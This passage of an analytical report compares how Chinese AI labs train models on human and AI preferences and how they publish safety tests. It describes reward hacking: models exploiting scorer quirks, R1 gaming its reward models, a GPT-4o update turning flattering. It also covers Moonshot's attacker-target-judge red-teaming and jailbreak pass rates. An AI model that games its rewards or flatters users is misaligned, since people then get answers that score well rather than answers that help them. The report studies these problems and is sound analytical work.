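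Seed then trained a reward model on the human comparisons from Doubao 1.5 Pro, mostly of creative writing and summaries. The model compares two answers instead of scoring each alone. The reward is the probability it assigns to "YES" or "NO" when asked whether one answer is better. Seed says direct comparison keeps the model from giving too much weight to irrelevant details.

Using a probability also puts both kinds of reward on a similar scale. Suppose an ordinary reward model scores a good answer to the drain question two points above its rival, and a strange answer that exploits a quirk of the scorer seven points above. Exploiting the quirk adds five points, while a correct maths answer earns at most one, so the model would learn the quirk much faster than the maths. Under the usual formula for preferences, a two-point lead becomes an 88% chance of winning and a seven-point lead becomes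 99.9%, so exploiting the quirk adds only 0.12. Seed found that training on a mixture of maths and conversation became more stable with this method, and suggests that the absence of extreme scores may be the reason.

For some tasks, Seed combined the verdict of a judge with the preference score. It then trained the model to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = L_PPO + μ · L_NLL

L_PPO is the reinforcement learning term, which makes answers more likely if they do better than the value model predicted. L_NLL is lower when the model gives a high probability to its own answers that have already succeeded, so it trains the model to imitate them. μ sets the weight of L_NLL. Seed also changed PPO's clipping so that an unlikely word can gain more probability in a single update.

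Seed's use of a value model set it apart from DeepSeek and Moonshot, which compared each answer with the average of its group. Seed had developed methods of both kinds, VAPO with a value model and DAPO without one. A test version of Seed's model scored 79% on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, when trained with VAPO, compared with 73% when trained with DAPO. Seed trained the value model in advance, as the Fudan and ByteDance researchers had recommended in 2023.

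Expert human evaluators compared the finished model with DeepSeek's R1 in multi-turn conversations, and Seed reports an 8% advantage for its model. Seed variously calls this figure a "win ratio", a lead in win rate and a rise in users' positive feedback. It is most likely the share of conversations won minus the share lost.

Much of what the model learned about people's preferences came from data that predated Wu. The human comparisons and the fine-tuning data for tasks without a checkable answer, including safety examples, came from Doubao 1.5 Pro. In his first two months, Wu could have influenced how Seed turned those comparisons into rewards, but he can't have written the instructions the raters had followed.

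### Looking for Google in the method

Wu is a co-author of three papers that *Seed1.5-Thinking* credits for its methods: VAPO, DAPO and a paper on comparing answers in pairs. All three came out within weeks of his arrival, and lab heads are often listed on papers whose main ideas came from their staff. Lin Yan, a core contributor to the model, is a more consistent link between the papers than Wu. Yan co-authored all three, as well as two other ByteDance reinforcement learning papers that *Seed1.5-Thinking* cites and that don't list Wu as an author.

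The report's 23 references include two Gemini models, a 2022 Google paper on getting models to write out their reasoning, and Alpa, a system with Google co-authors that spreads training over many chips. None of these is about preference training.

The Google work closest to Seed's methods is *Generative Verifiers*, an August 2024 paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, which the report doesn't cite. The researchers asked a model whether an answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. In another version, the model reasoned before giving its verdict. Seed used the probability score in its reward model and the reasoning step in its second maths judge. Wu was a senior figure on Gemini at the time and may have heard of this work before it came out.

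But the paper was public six months before Wu changed jobs, so any lab could have read it. Researchers at Stanford and the startup SynthLabs also published a similar method that October.

The loss function also resembles the one used to train Wu's 2016 translation system, which combined a reward with a term for imitating human translations. Seed's model instead imitates its own successful answers. OpenAI and Moonshot use a similar loss, called PTX, so Wu's new colleagues could have thought of it without him.

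### When Wu took charge of Doubao

February 2025 may also be the wrong date for the comparison. Before Wu came, Zhu Wenjia headed Seed, having run ByteDance's news app Toutiao and managed TikTok's algorithms. Wu took over basic research, while Zhu kept the work on model applications and continued to report to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo. Zhu began reporting to Wu only after October 2025, according to *字节Seed大重组* (Tech商业, 2026), a guest commentary on TMTPost. Zhu's application team later became Seed's chat post-training department, so for his first eight months or so Wu had no formal authority over the team closest to Doubao's conversational behaviour.

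In early 2025, soon after Wu arrived, Huang Wenhao started reporting to him and moved mainly into evaluating models, as 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *字节Seed模型评测负责人黄文灏离职*. Huang had joined Seed in August 2024 to plan and manage technical projects. A new leader from a large American lab might well want a senior person in charge of evaluation, and Wu's translation paper had shown how an automatic score can mislead, but nobody has reported whose idea the move was. Huang left in autumn 2026.

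Seed2.0, launched in February 2026, is a better place to look for Wu's influence on Doubao. ByteDance writes in the *Seed2.0 Model Card* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) that large-scale product feedback shapes its optimisation. For Doubao, this meant prioritising following instructions reliably, knowing obscure facts and handling long texts. For Trae, ByteDance's coding tool, it meant prioritising code reasoning and the quality of web pages.

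On ByteDance's own test of 912 complex Chinese requests, the score for matching a requested tone rose from 61.3 for the previous model, Seed1.8, to 76.5 for Seed2.0 Pro. Tone here includes sarcasm and the manner of a character who acts cold but is secretly fond of someone. The overall score rose much less, from 72.9 to 75.3, and the score for including required content fell slightly. ByteDance Seed's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) adds that the model ranked sixth for text on LMSYS Arena on 16 February.

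"Product feedback" could mean ratings, complaints or experiments that show different versions to different users, and each would teach a model different things. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, and part of the reason for the flattery was the weight the update gave to users' thumbs-up ratings. ByteDance wouldn't have needed Wu to suggest using product feedback, since it has plenty of experience with it, as Google does. It built its business on recommending videos and articles according to what people watched and read.

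Seed2.0 Pro is weak on factual accuracy, an area where Google's influence might have been visible. On FactScore, which checks claims in short biographies, it scored 71.2, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models in the same comparison all scored above 90. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, it scored 36.0, compared with 72.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. ByteDance acknowledges that its model trails Gemini on obscure knowledge. This is only slight evidence against the idea that Wu brought over Google's methods for accuracy, because such scores also depend heavily on a model's size and pre-training data.

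### The decision not to distil

ByteDance's leaders say they have rejected distillation. At a Seed meeting in July 2026, founder Zhang Yiming said the company would "firmly reject distillation", and in August Liang told staff to "accept falling behind in the short term", according to Cheng's *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data*.

Zhu explained the reasons in a talk on 3 December, which 邓 and 张 (2026) summarise in *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线*. Seed had debated whether to use distillation, since it is the easiest way to release a strong model within a few months. But Zhu expects models' written reasoning to become harder to read, which would leave less worth copying. Distillation also hides mistakes. If Seed adds a few trillion tokens of another model's output during post-training, its scores go up, but its researchers can no longer tell whether their own pre-training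 has improved, and they don't learn how the data was produced. Zhu admitted that Seed is still clearly behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

ByteDance made these statements about itself in a year when Washington was accusing its rivals of theft. They are consistent with its absence from the American agencies' list of accused companies. They also match what it said about Doubao 1.5 Pro in January 2025, so the policy seems to predate Wu's arrival. Seed did use unnamed leading reasoning models to find errors in its maths data for Seed1.5-Thinking, but people then checked the doubtful cases, and it seems unlikely that Doubao would pick up a rival model's behaviour that way. If Doubao turns out to behave like an American chatbot, distillation is a less likely explanation than it is for Kimi.

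### Five departments

Seed reorganised its foundation-model team in August 2026. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) lists four new departments. Seed added a fifth, for safety and alignment, in October. The names of the department heads come from Tech商业.

| Department | Head | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrain Data | Li Chenggang | Text, code, image and speech data |
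| Horizon RL | Tang Shengyu | Reinforcement learning to raise general ability |
| Product Posttrain-Work | Qin Yujia | Agents and business uses |
| Product Posttrain-Chat | Zhu Wenjia | Consumer chat models |
| Model-Alignment & Preparedness | Yan Lin | Behaviour specifications, alignment training, safety tests and monitoring |

Different people now lead the reinforcement learning that makes models smarter and the training that makes them pleasant to talk to. Zhu, whose background is in ByteDance's news and video apps, is responsible for the chat models. *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (王, 2026) also describes Zhu as one of the people in charge of post-training.

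Yan Lin, who heads the fifth department and reports to Wu, was already in charge of alignment for Doubao and is almost certainly the Lin Yan of the reinforcement learning papers. The department takes in Seed's existing Responsible AI team and some of the chat staff, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). Its work includes keeping agents within the limits users have authorised and preventing models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026), citing the news site The Paper, calls it the first department of its kind at a leading Chinese lab.

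Tech商业 credits Wu with bringing a rigorous management style from Google DeepMind, but doesn't say which practices came from there. The new department may be modelled on DeepMind's AI Safety and Alignment organisation, which brought several teams together in February 2024, while Wu was a vice-president at Google. But its name is closer to OpenAI's terminology. OpenAI set up a "Preparedness" team in 2023 to study the same weapons risks, and published a specification of its models' behaviour in 2024. DeepMind calls its own policy a Frontier Safety Framework. Wu never worked at OpenAI, so Seed probably took the word "Preparedness" from OpenAI's publications or from someone else who knew them.

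Chinese rules may also have prompted the department's creation. Five months earlier, the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies issued guidance requiring agents to stay within the authority that users give them and calling for attack detection and outside testing. 郑 (2026), in *字节Seed单设安全部门*, points out that the guidance overlaps with the department's duties but doubts that regulation alone explains the decision. Seed had also just released a model designed to carry out tasks across many tools, which gave it a practical reason to worry about agents. Wu had been at Seed for 20 months by then, so the timing fits the guidance and the new product better than his arrival.

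Zheng also notes that ByteDance hasn't disclosed whether the department can demand more tests or delay a release. Knowing this would tell us more about Wu's priorities than the department's name does. If Yan's staff can stop a launch, Wu has given them real power over Zhu's products.

### Data, moderation and ByteDance's own habits

In June 2026, ByteDance began forming a separate unit for AI data and security, at the same level as Seed and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The unit's head is Adam Wang (Wang Yinglei), who used to run live streaming and platform responsibility at TikTok.

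Most of the unit's work is ordinary data work, though Wang's background might suggest that ByteDance is applying TikTok's content moderation to its chatbots. According to Cheng, the unit grew out of a team of about 100 people that bought data and checked its quality, first for TikTok and the overseas version of Doubao and later for Seed. It now has around 1,000 people, who set data standards, buy and clean data, generate synthetic data and evaluate the results. Some of them handle security and compliance, but nothing suggests that they decide what Doubao refuses.

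Moderation may still have helped ByteDance indirectly with preference training. A company that moderates videos has to write rules for difficult cases, teach thousands of people to apply them and check whether those people agree with each other. Collecting preference data takes the same skills. ByteDance had them long before it built a chatbot, and they are a simpler explanation for its ability to collect human judgments than anything Wu learned at Google.

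ByteDance had also copied Google's management without Wu's help. It had long used OKRs, the system of written goals that Google made famous. Seed Edge, which Seed set up in early 2025 for long-term research, dropped OKRs so its researchers could explore without quarterly targets.

### Recruits from Qwen

Seed has also hired from other Chinese labs. Zhou Chang, a former technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, joined in 2024 and ran Seed's work on images and video. He had left by November 2026, according to 钛媒体's *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图*, which describes a contest between outside recruits and employees who had built their careers at the company. In its account, the winner was Zeng Yan, who joined ByteDance straight from university in 2021.

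Yu Bowen, who led post-training for Qwen, also reportedly joined Seed in 2026, but the move is unconfirmed. If it happened, it could matter more for preference training than Wu's arrival, because Yu had been running post-training until very recently, whereas Wu oversaw it as one of many responsibilities. Seed's methods might then become more like Qwen's, and a later before-and-after comparison would have to separate Yu's influence from Wu's.

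## Preference training at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Tencent

In December 2024, DeepSeek wrote that it had trained its V3 model with "the constitutional AI approach" and cited Anthropic's paper. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has no American degree or employer. Seven months later Moonshot, a returnee-led lab, described a related method for K2 without citing that paper. If American methods reached China mainly through returnee leaders, one would expect Moonshot to cite the paper rather than DeepSeek.

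DeepSeek and Z.ai have leaders who trained in China. Alibaba and Tencent are harder to classify because Zhou Jingren came to Alibaba from Microsoft and Yao Shunyu came to Tencent from OpenAI, though Tencent was already training its Hunyuan models when Yao arrived.

### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek trained V3 with rule-based rewards wherever it could. A program checked maths answers and ran tests on code. For requests with no right answer, such as one for a short story, a reward model scored the reply. To make the reward model harder to exploit, DeepSeek trained it on examples that included the reasoning behind each score, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

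DeepSeek also used V3 itself to judge open-ended answers, collecting several verdicts and using the vote as feedback. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers, V3 scored 87.0 with one verdict and 89.6 with six. The best Claude model in the comparison scored 88.7 with one verdict. But voting only removes random errors, so a judge biased toward confident answers will probably prefer them in all six verdicts.

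DeepSeek calls this voting constitutional AI. It describes the method in one paragraph, without listing any principles or mentioning a phase in which the model criticises and rewrites its answers. It used the method for open-ended questions in general, while Anthropic had used AI judgments for harmlessness. Whether the name fits depends on how constitutional AI is defined. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the constitution as the judging model's prompt, which specifies the desirable kinds of answers. DeepSeek does mention "additional constitutional inputs", so V3 probably had some written principles to judge by.

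DeepSeek adopted Anthropic's best-known method and kept Anthropic's name for it, but it did not need a returnee leader to do so. Anthropic's paper had been public for two years by then, and anyone at DeepSeek could have suggested trying the method. That person may well have studied in the United States, as many of DeepSeek's researchers have.

DeepSeek then used V3's judgments in training its reasoning model, R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how the company built a reward model for helpfulness. DeepSeek showed V3 two answers to a request and asked which was better. It repeated this four times for each pair, with the answers in random order because models tend to favour an answer for its position. It averaged the verdicts and kept only pairs with a clear winner. It also kept winners and losers similar in length overall, so that the reward model would not learn to prefer long answers. This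 left 66,000 pairs. The judging prompt came from Arena-Hard, a benchmark by researchers at Berkeley.

For safety, DeepSeek trained a second reward model on 106,000 requests with answers labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. The helpfulness model scored only R1's final answer, but the safety model also scored the reasoning. R1 could therefore lose reward for working out how to make a poison even if it left the recipe out of its reply.

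DeepSeek treated each request as either a helpfulness request or a safety request and gave R1's response only the matching reward. The question about the blocked drain would probably count as a helpfulness request. A warning about chlorine gas would then increase R1's reward only if V3 had tended to rate such warnings as helpful.

DeepSeek used these two reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final reinforcement learning stage, because R1 learned to exploit them if training went on longer. Over the whole stage, R1's score on Arena-Hard rose from 75.6 to 92.3. That gain may overstate the improvement, since DeepSeek had trained R1 to score well with a judge that used Arena-Hard's prompt. But R1 also gained 25 points on AlpacaEval, another test of open-ended answers, so it probably became more pleasant to use.

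### Rubrics in V3.2 and V4

DeepSeek then moved towards judges that write out an evaluation before giving a score. In April, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) described a reward model that writes its own principles, and again tested voting. The model's average score on four benchmarks rose from 69.9 with one verdict to 71.0 with 32, a small gain for a lot of extra computing. By December, DeepSeek was training V3.2 with a judge that had separate rubrics for each general request (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025).

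*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula for such a reward:

reward = Σₖ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

Here *x* is the request, *y* is the answer, cₖ is the k-th criterion, s is the answer's score on that criterion and wₖ is the criterion's weight. The earlier drain rubric gave 3 points for warning against mixing cleaners, 2 for suggesting a mechanical fix first and 1 for brevity. A long reply that meets the first two criteria earns 5 points, and a short one that omits only the warning earns 3. If the lab sets the warning's weight to zero, the long reply earns 2 and the short one still earns 3, so training teaches the model to drop the warning.

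The formula is the same in both cases, so we can infer very little about what a lab wants its model to do from its use of rubric rewards. DeepSeek describes V3.2's rubrics only in general terms.

For V4, DeepSeek stopped using separate reward models that output only a score. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model being trained also grades answers to open-ended requests against rubrics. DeepSeek improves the model's grading and writing together through reinforcement learning, and says this requires only a small set of human annotations. Moonshot had published a similar method for K2 eleven months earlier, and seven months before that, DeepSeek had V3 evaluate its own answers by voting. The two labs may have borrowed from each other, or both may have followed the same literature.

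Because DeepSeek used so few human annotations, the source of the judge's first preferences matters a great deal. DeepSeek mentions only the annotations and the model's own reasoning. But in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude to grade answers against rubrics. If those grades helped train V4's judge, V4 probably got more of Anthropic's preferences from them than from the constitutional AI paper.

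DeepSeek also changed how it combines skills. It trains more than ten specialist models, in fields such as mathematics and coding, and then merges them by making this loss as small as possible:

loss = Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(π ‖ πᵢ)

π is the merged model, πᵢ is the i-th specialist and wᵢ is that specialist's weight. KL measures how far the merged model's word probabilities are from the specialist's, on answers that the merged model wrote itself. Z.ai had used a version of this technique, called on-policy distillation, four months earlier, and Moonshot used one for K3 a month later.

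DeepSeek cites a 2025 post by the American startup Thinking Machines as one of its sources for the technique. That post built on results from Alibaba's Qwen3, so the idea had passed from Hangzhou to San Francisco and back within about a year through public documents.

### Z.ai

Z.ai has relied more on human judgment. It trained GLM-4.5 with rules, human feedback and model feedback (*GLM-4.5*, 2025). For general improvement, it used only about 5,000 prompts in 139 narrow categories. Annotators compared answers on criteria including safety and factual correctness, and Z.ai trained a reward model on their choices. A judge model also scored answers, using different rubrics depending on whether the prompt had a known answer. The training from human feedback is ordinary RLHF, used here by a lab whose founder made his career at Tsinghua.

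Z.ai dealt separately with rare faults, such as mixing two languages or repeating a sentence. These often appeared in fewer than 1% of answers, so a batch of 500 would contain at most about five examples to learn from. Z.ai therefore collected requests that were likely to trigger the faults and penalised GLM-4.5 when its answers contained them. Labs use red-teaming data in much the same way for more dangerous behaviour.

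Z.ai set three aims for GLM-5: basic correctness, "emotional intelligence" and quality on particular tasks such as translation. Safety was not one of them, although annotators had considered it for GLM-4.5. Z.ai may have trained GLM-5 for safety elsewhere.

*GLM-5* (2026) also explains why Z.ai still combines several kinds of reward. Reward models that only output a score are consistent and take little compute to run, but the model in training learns to exploit them. Judge models that write out an evaluation are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more. Rules are precise, but they can't measure the quality of writing such as a condolence letter.

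Z.ai also gave GLM-5 answers written by human experts as examples of style, because models that learn only from model-written answers tend to become wordy and formulaic. The effect may not have lasted, since the best detectors in the tests by Desai and colleagues classified most texts from the later GLM-5.3 as Claude's. Either Z.ai had stopped using the human examples by then, or other parts of the training outweighed them.

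Z.ai is open about following Anthropic's products. In footnotes, it credits Claude's documentation for interleaved thinking, in which a model reasons again before each response or tool use, and notes that Claude also keeps its earlier reasoning during long tasks. Z.ai also used American models to choose training problems, looking for maths and science problems that GLM-4.7 usually got wrong but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. Neither practice is preference training, but Z.ai could learn from American labs in both ways without hiring anyone who had worked at one.

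### Alibaba

Alibaba adopted an Anthropic method more than a year before DeepSeek did. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes training a reward model in two steps. Alibaba first trained the model on a very large collection of comparisons to teach it roughly what people like, a step it calls preference model pretraining and credits to Anthropic. It then refined the model on people's judgments of Qwen's own answers, to prepare it for the answers it would have to score. Alibaba tested the reward model on preference data from several American groups, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

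By May 2025, preference training was only a part of the last of four stages. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) sets them out for the largest models:

1. Alibaba fine-tunes the model on long worked solutions, to teach it the basic pattern of reasoning.
2. It runs reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. In 170 steps, the largest model's score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 70.1 to 85.1.
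3. It fine-tunes the model to answer with or without reasoning, as the user prefers. Automatically generated checklists help to assess the quality of the quick answers.
4. It runs reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, each with its own scoring criteria.

In the fourth stage, rules check things like format and length. Where Alibaba has a reference answer, an older Qwen model scores the new answer against it. For everything else, Alibaba uses a reward model trained on human preferences, mainly to make Qwen more helpful and engaging.

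Alibaba skipped these stages for the smaller Qwen3 models and trained them to imitate the larger ones, using about a tenth of the computing time. Any behavior the largest models had learned from human raters therefore reached the smaller ones only indirectly.

Alibaba's checklists and task-specific criteria, which resemble rubrics, came out two months before Scale AI's *Rubrics as Rewards*. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, an August 2025 paper from Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant Group, describes training a Qwen model with more than 10,000 rubrics. By the time later work such as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cited both the Scale AI and Ant papers, a lab could learn the technique from either American or Chinese research.

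Microsoft is an unlikely source of Alibaba's preference training methods, since Zhou Jingren left the company before the first RLHF paper. He may still have brought Alibaba a good understanding of how to run very large computing jobs, which post-training requires. Lin Junyang, the Qwen team's technical lead when Qwen3 came out, studied at Peking University.

### Tencent

Tencent used preference training long before it hired Yao. It used DPO to train Hunyuan-Large, released in November 2024. Some of the answer pairs came from a fixed collection. For others, the model wrote several new answers and a reward model picked the best and the worst. Tencent also trained the model to imitate the preferred answers, which keeps DPO from making them less likely along with the rejected ones.

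Hunyuan-A13B, which Tencent released in June 2025, also predates Yao's arrival. The *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) cites *Generative Verifiers*, the Google DeepMind paper whose method Seed's judges resemble, and a ByteDance paper on comparing answers in pairs, co-written by Wu Yonghui, a former Google vice-president. Tencent's researchers could therefore read about both companies' work without employing anyone from either.

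Yuan Yufeng moved to Tencent from Seed, so changes in Tencent's methods after Yao's arrival may not be due to Yao. If Tencent's later models use a value model, as Seed's did, Yuan is a more likely source than Yao.

A heavier emphasis on agents would fit Yao's work better. His τ-bench tests whether an agent follows a company's rules while dealing with a simulated customer, and Tencent could easily train models on similar tasks. Any other lab could do the same, since the benchmark has been public since 2024 and Moonshot has already cited it.

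### Six labs side by side

| Lab | Leader's background | Source of feedback on open-ended answers | Criteria published with the method | Western methods or tests cited by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng: home-trained | V3's votes; V3's comparisons for R1; V4's own grading | R1's judging prompt | Constitutional AI (Anthropic); Arena-Hard (Berkeley) |
| Z.ai | Tang Jie: home-trained | Human comparisons, rules and judge models | Names of the dimensions only | Interleaved thinking (Anthropic) |
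| Alibaba | Zhou Jingren: Columbia, Microsoft until 2015 | Human comparisons, rules and an older Qwen model | Names of the broad aims only | Preference model pretraining (Anthropic) |
| Tencent | Yao Shunyu: Princeton, OpenAI until 2025 | Preference pairs and a reward model, before Yao | Unclear | DPO (Stanford); *Generative Verifiers* (Google DeepMind and others) |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin: Carnegie Mellon, internships at Facebook and Google | K2's own rankings | Five rubrics | PTX loss (OpenAI); FACTS Grounding (Google) |
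| ByteDance Seed | Wu Yonghui: Google until 2025 | Human comparisons and judge models | None for open-ended answers | PPO (OpenAI) |

The three labs that cite Anthropic for a method are DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, and none of their leaders worked there. The labs' choice of feedback doesn't track their leaders' backgrounds either. DeepSeek and Moonshot moved towards models that judge themselves, while Z.ai and Seed kept large roles for human comparisons. Each pair has one home-trained leader and one returnee.

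DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba also share GRPO, which DeepSeek invented. In its original form, the algorithm turns each answer's reward into an advantage, the number that decides how strongly training encourages or discourages the answer:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If four answers to the drain question earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, their advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 give the same advantages because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so it can turn meaningless differences in a reward model's scores into strong training signals. By V3.2, DeepSeek had stopped dividing and used only the reward minus the average, as in Moonshot's objective. Z.ai still divided in GLM-5. These labs seem to have learned more from one another than from any American company, at least about the algorithm.

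### How much six labs can show

A lab does not need a leader who trained or worked in America to use any of the broad methods in the table. Neither DeepSeek nor Z.ai has such a leader, yet DeepSeek has used AI feedback under written principles, Z.ai has used RLHF, and both have used rubrics.

The table can't rule out that returnee leaders made a difference at their own labs. For example, Yang's years abroad might have led Moonshot to adopt its self-judging method in July 2025 instead of December. That influence would have been commercially valuable, but the table would look the same.

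A perfect split between the two groups wouldn't prove much either. There are 15 ways to choose two labs from six, so if exactly two share an unusual practice by chance, the probability that they are the two with home-trained leaders is 1 in 15, or about 7%. Someone who checks ten such practices has about a 50% chance of finding at least one that separates the groups perfectly.

Even this calculation wrongly assumes that the labs choose independently. They share teachers, staff and reading. "Home-trained" also describes only a lab's leader, and any DeepSeek researchers who have worked abroad could have brought back a useful habit.

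The labs also publish much more about their algorithms than about the criteria their judges apply. A leader who had spent years at Google might well use the same algorithm as everyone else but instruct raters differently about when caution is helpful and when it is just annoying. Moonshot's five rubrics show some of these choices, but for the other labs, the public mostly knows only who or what does the judging.

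## Red-teaming and published safety testing

Moonshot's published rubrics for Kimi barely cover harm, so its safety tests are a better place to look for an American lab's standards. A company that had adopted Google's approach to testing would probably publish some of the same kinds of results, which outsiders can check for without seeing internal guidelines.

### How Moonshot attacks its own model

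*Kimi K2* describes Moonshot's red-teaming process. People write seed prompts on common risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination. An attack model turns each prompt into many harder versions, and the target model answers them. A judge model then uses a written rubric to classify each attack as a success or failure.

Moonshot lists this pipeline alongside maths and coding as a source of checkable rewards, so the verdicts presumably feed into K2's reinforcement learning. Moonshot doesn't mention balancing the attacks with harmless requests to prevent over-refusal, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, but it may have done so elsewhere in K2's training.

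The division of roles into attacker, target and judge goes back at least to a DeepMind paper from February 2022, more than two years after Yang Zhilin left Google. In that paper, one language model attacked another and a classifier judged the answers. Moonshot cites no source for its pipeline, and by 2025 the idea was so common that any lab could have learned it from papers or free software.

### K2's test results

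Moonshot then tested the finished model with Promptfoo, an American open-source tool that generates hostile prompts. The test covered 47 types of misbehaviour in five categories. The categories are rather mixed. "Criminal" includes both biological weapons and copyright violations, and "misinformation" includes endorsing a competitor.

For each type, Moonshot tried plain requests and several kinds of attack. Each combination had three prompts, or six if Promptfoo could write them in both English and Chinese. People reviewed the results over several rounds, with one reviewer for each test set. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model passed in five of the 25 combinations of category and attack.

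| Category and type of prompt | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content, plain | 98.04 | 90.45 | 99.02 | 98.53 |
| Criminal, plain | 100 | 99.62 | 95.45 | 99.24 |
| Criminal, iterative attack | 57.57 | 21.21 | 25.76 | 53.03 |
| Security, plain | 77.84 | 75.57 | 70.46 | 90.09 |
| Security, iterative attack | 43.90 | 60.97 | 43.90 | 78.04 |

The test was too small to justify reporting scores to two decimal places. The criminal category has 11 types of misbehaviour, and six prompts for each would make 66. The percentages fit that total, with K2 passing 38 prompts under the iterative attack, Qwen3 passing 35 and DeepSeek-V3 passing 14. With 66 prompts, K2's score has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Its lead of three prompts over Qwen3 is too small to show that it is safer, but its lead of 24 over DeepSeek-V3 is much too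 large to be luck.

K2's weakness in security also looks real. The scores are consistent with a set of 41 prompts, of which K2 passed 18 and Qwen3 passed 32. K2 failed more than a fifth of even the plain, undisguised security prompts.

The test is least informative about the worst dangers. Chemical and biological weapons were one of the 11 criminal types, so each kind of attack probably included only six prompts about them. Even if K2 passed all six, its true failure rate could be as high as 39%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Prompts of the same type also resemble one another, so the effective sample is even smaller. The full results allow 75 comparisons between K2 and another model, so about four would look significant by chance even if all the models were equally safe.

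A larger test is feasible. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on an unrelated model family from the Institute of Foundation Models, describes running Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash through 88 English safety tasks and scoring 16,458 answers per model. About 187 answers per task is enough to cut the margin of error on a typical task to about seven points. A separate set of 311 tasks covers agents that use browsers, files and code, and so can do damage directly if they take a wrong step.

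Some of K2's passes may also be weaker evidence of safety than they appear. Moonshot notes that a prompt can lose its original meaning after several rounds of rewriting, and a harmless answer to a garbled request doesn't show that the model resisted an attack. The company also acknowledges that human review was partly subjective and that some of the tests were designed for agents with tools, so they provide little information about a chatbot.

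Under the iterative attack, K2 did best on harmful and criminal content, which overlap with the risks in its seed prompts, but came last on privacy and joint last on security. One explanation is that K2 learned to resist attacks on the subjects it was trained on and generalised poorly to others, though Moonshot says it did not optimise K2 for particular test scenarios.

Moonshot's safety test compares K2 with three models, all of them Chinese. Moonshot had access to American models, since the same report compares K2 with Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini on coding, maths and general knowledge. Because the safety test leaves them out, readers can't use it to judge whether K2 meets an American standard.

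The scores don't match the leaders' backgrounds either. K2 had the best score outright in six of the 25 combinations, Qwen3 in seven, and DeepSeek's two models in seven between them. One of the security tests, CyberSecEval, comes from Meta, where Yang and his co-founder Wu Yuxin both worked, but Moonshot didn't need anyone from Meta to find it because Promptfoo includes it as an option.

### Safety in the later documents

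The benchmarks in *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) cover reasoning, coding, agents, images, video and computer use, with no separate category for safety. One of the coding benchmarks, CyberGym, tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities in real software from a general description of the weakness. K2.5 scored 41.3, compared with 50.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 17.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Moonshot presents this score as an ordinary strength in security analysis. It is a strength, but the same skill also helps attackers, so the test comes close to measuring a dangerous capability. An American lab with a frontier safety framework would normally ask whether a high score called for extra safeguards.

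ByteDance does much the same in *Seed2.0 Model Card*. Its evaluation framework and main results cover language, images, video, agents and economically useful work, but not red-teaming or refusal tests. They include biological reasoning as part of scientific discovery. ByteDance also shows Seed2.0 breaking a simplified cipher in 12 rounds, recovering the key and decrypting 100 messages. The cipher resembles one from the 1980s and isn't used to protect data today, but a safety team would want to know how far the skill extends.

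The closest thing to a safety test in those results is HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, in which doctors wrote the grading criteria. Seed2.0 Pro scored 57.7, behind GPT-5.2 at 63.3 and ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 36.3. A good score means fewer people get bad medical advice, but it doesn't show how the model responds to someone who wants to hurt others.

The term "model card" comes from Google. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2018, when Wu Yonghui was at Google, as a short document on what a model is for, how well it works for different groups of people and what ethical problems it raises. But the software-sharing site Hugging Face now uses the term for the description page of every model it hosts, so ByteDance could have taken it from almost anywhere. The main evaluation of Seed2.0 also has little in common with the original format.

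### DeepSeek's safety report on R1

DeepSeek, whose founder trained in China, has published a more thorough safety evaluation than either of these. It appeared with the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. DeepSeek compared R1 with American models, including GPT-4o and Claude, on public safety benchmarks. One of them, XSTest, also checks whether models refuse harmless requests. DeepSeek added its own test questions, tried the model in 50 languages and measured how well it resisted jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safety training.

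DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate without its provider filter, about the same as that of GPT-4o from May 2024, and much better with the filter on. The filter checks a conversation against a list of keywords, then has DeepSeek-V3 review anything suspicious. DeepSeek published the review prompt and advised companies that run R1 themselves to set up a similar filter.

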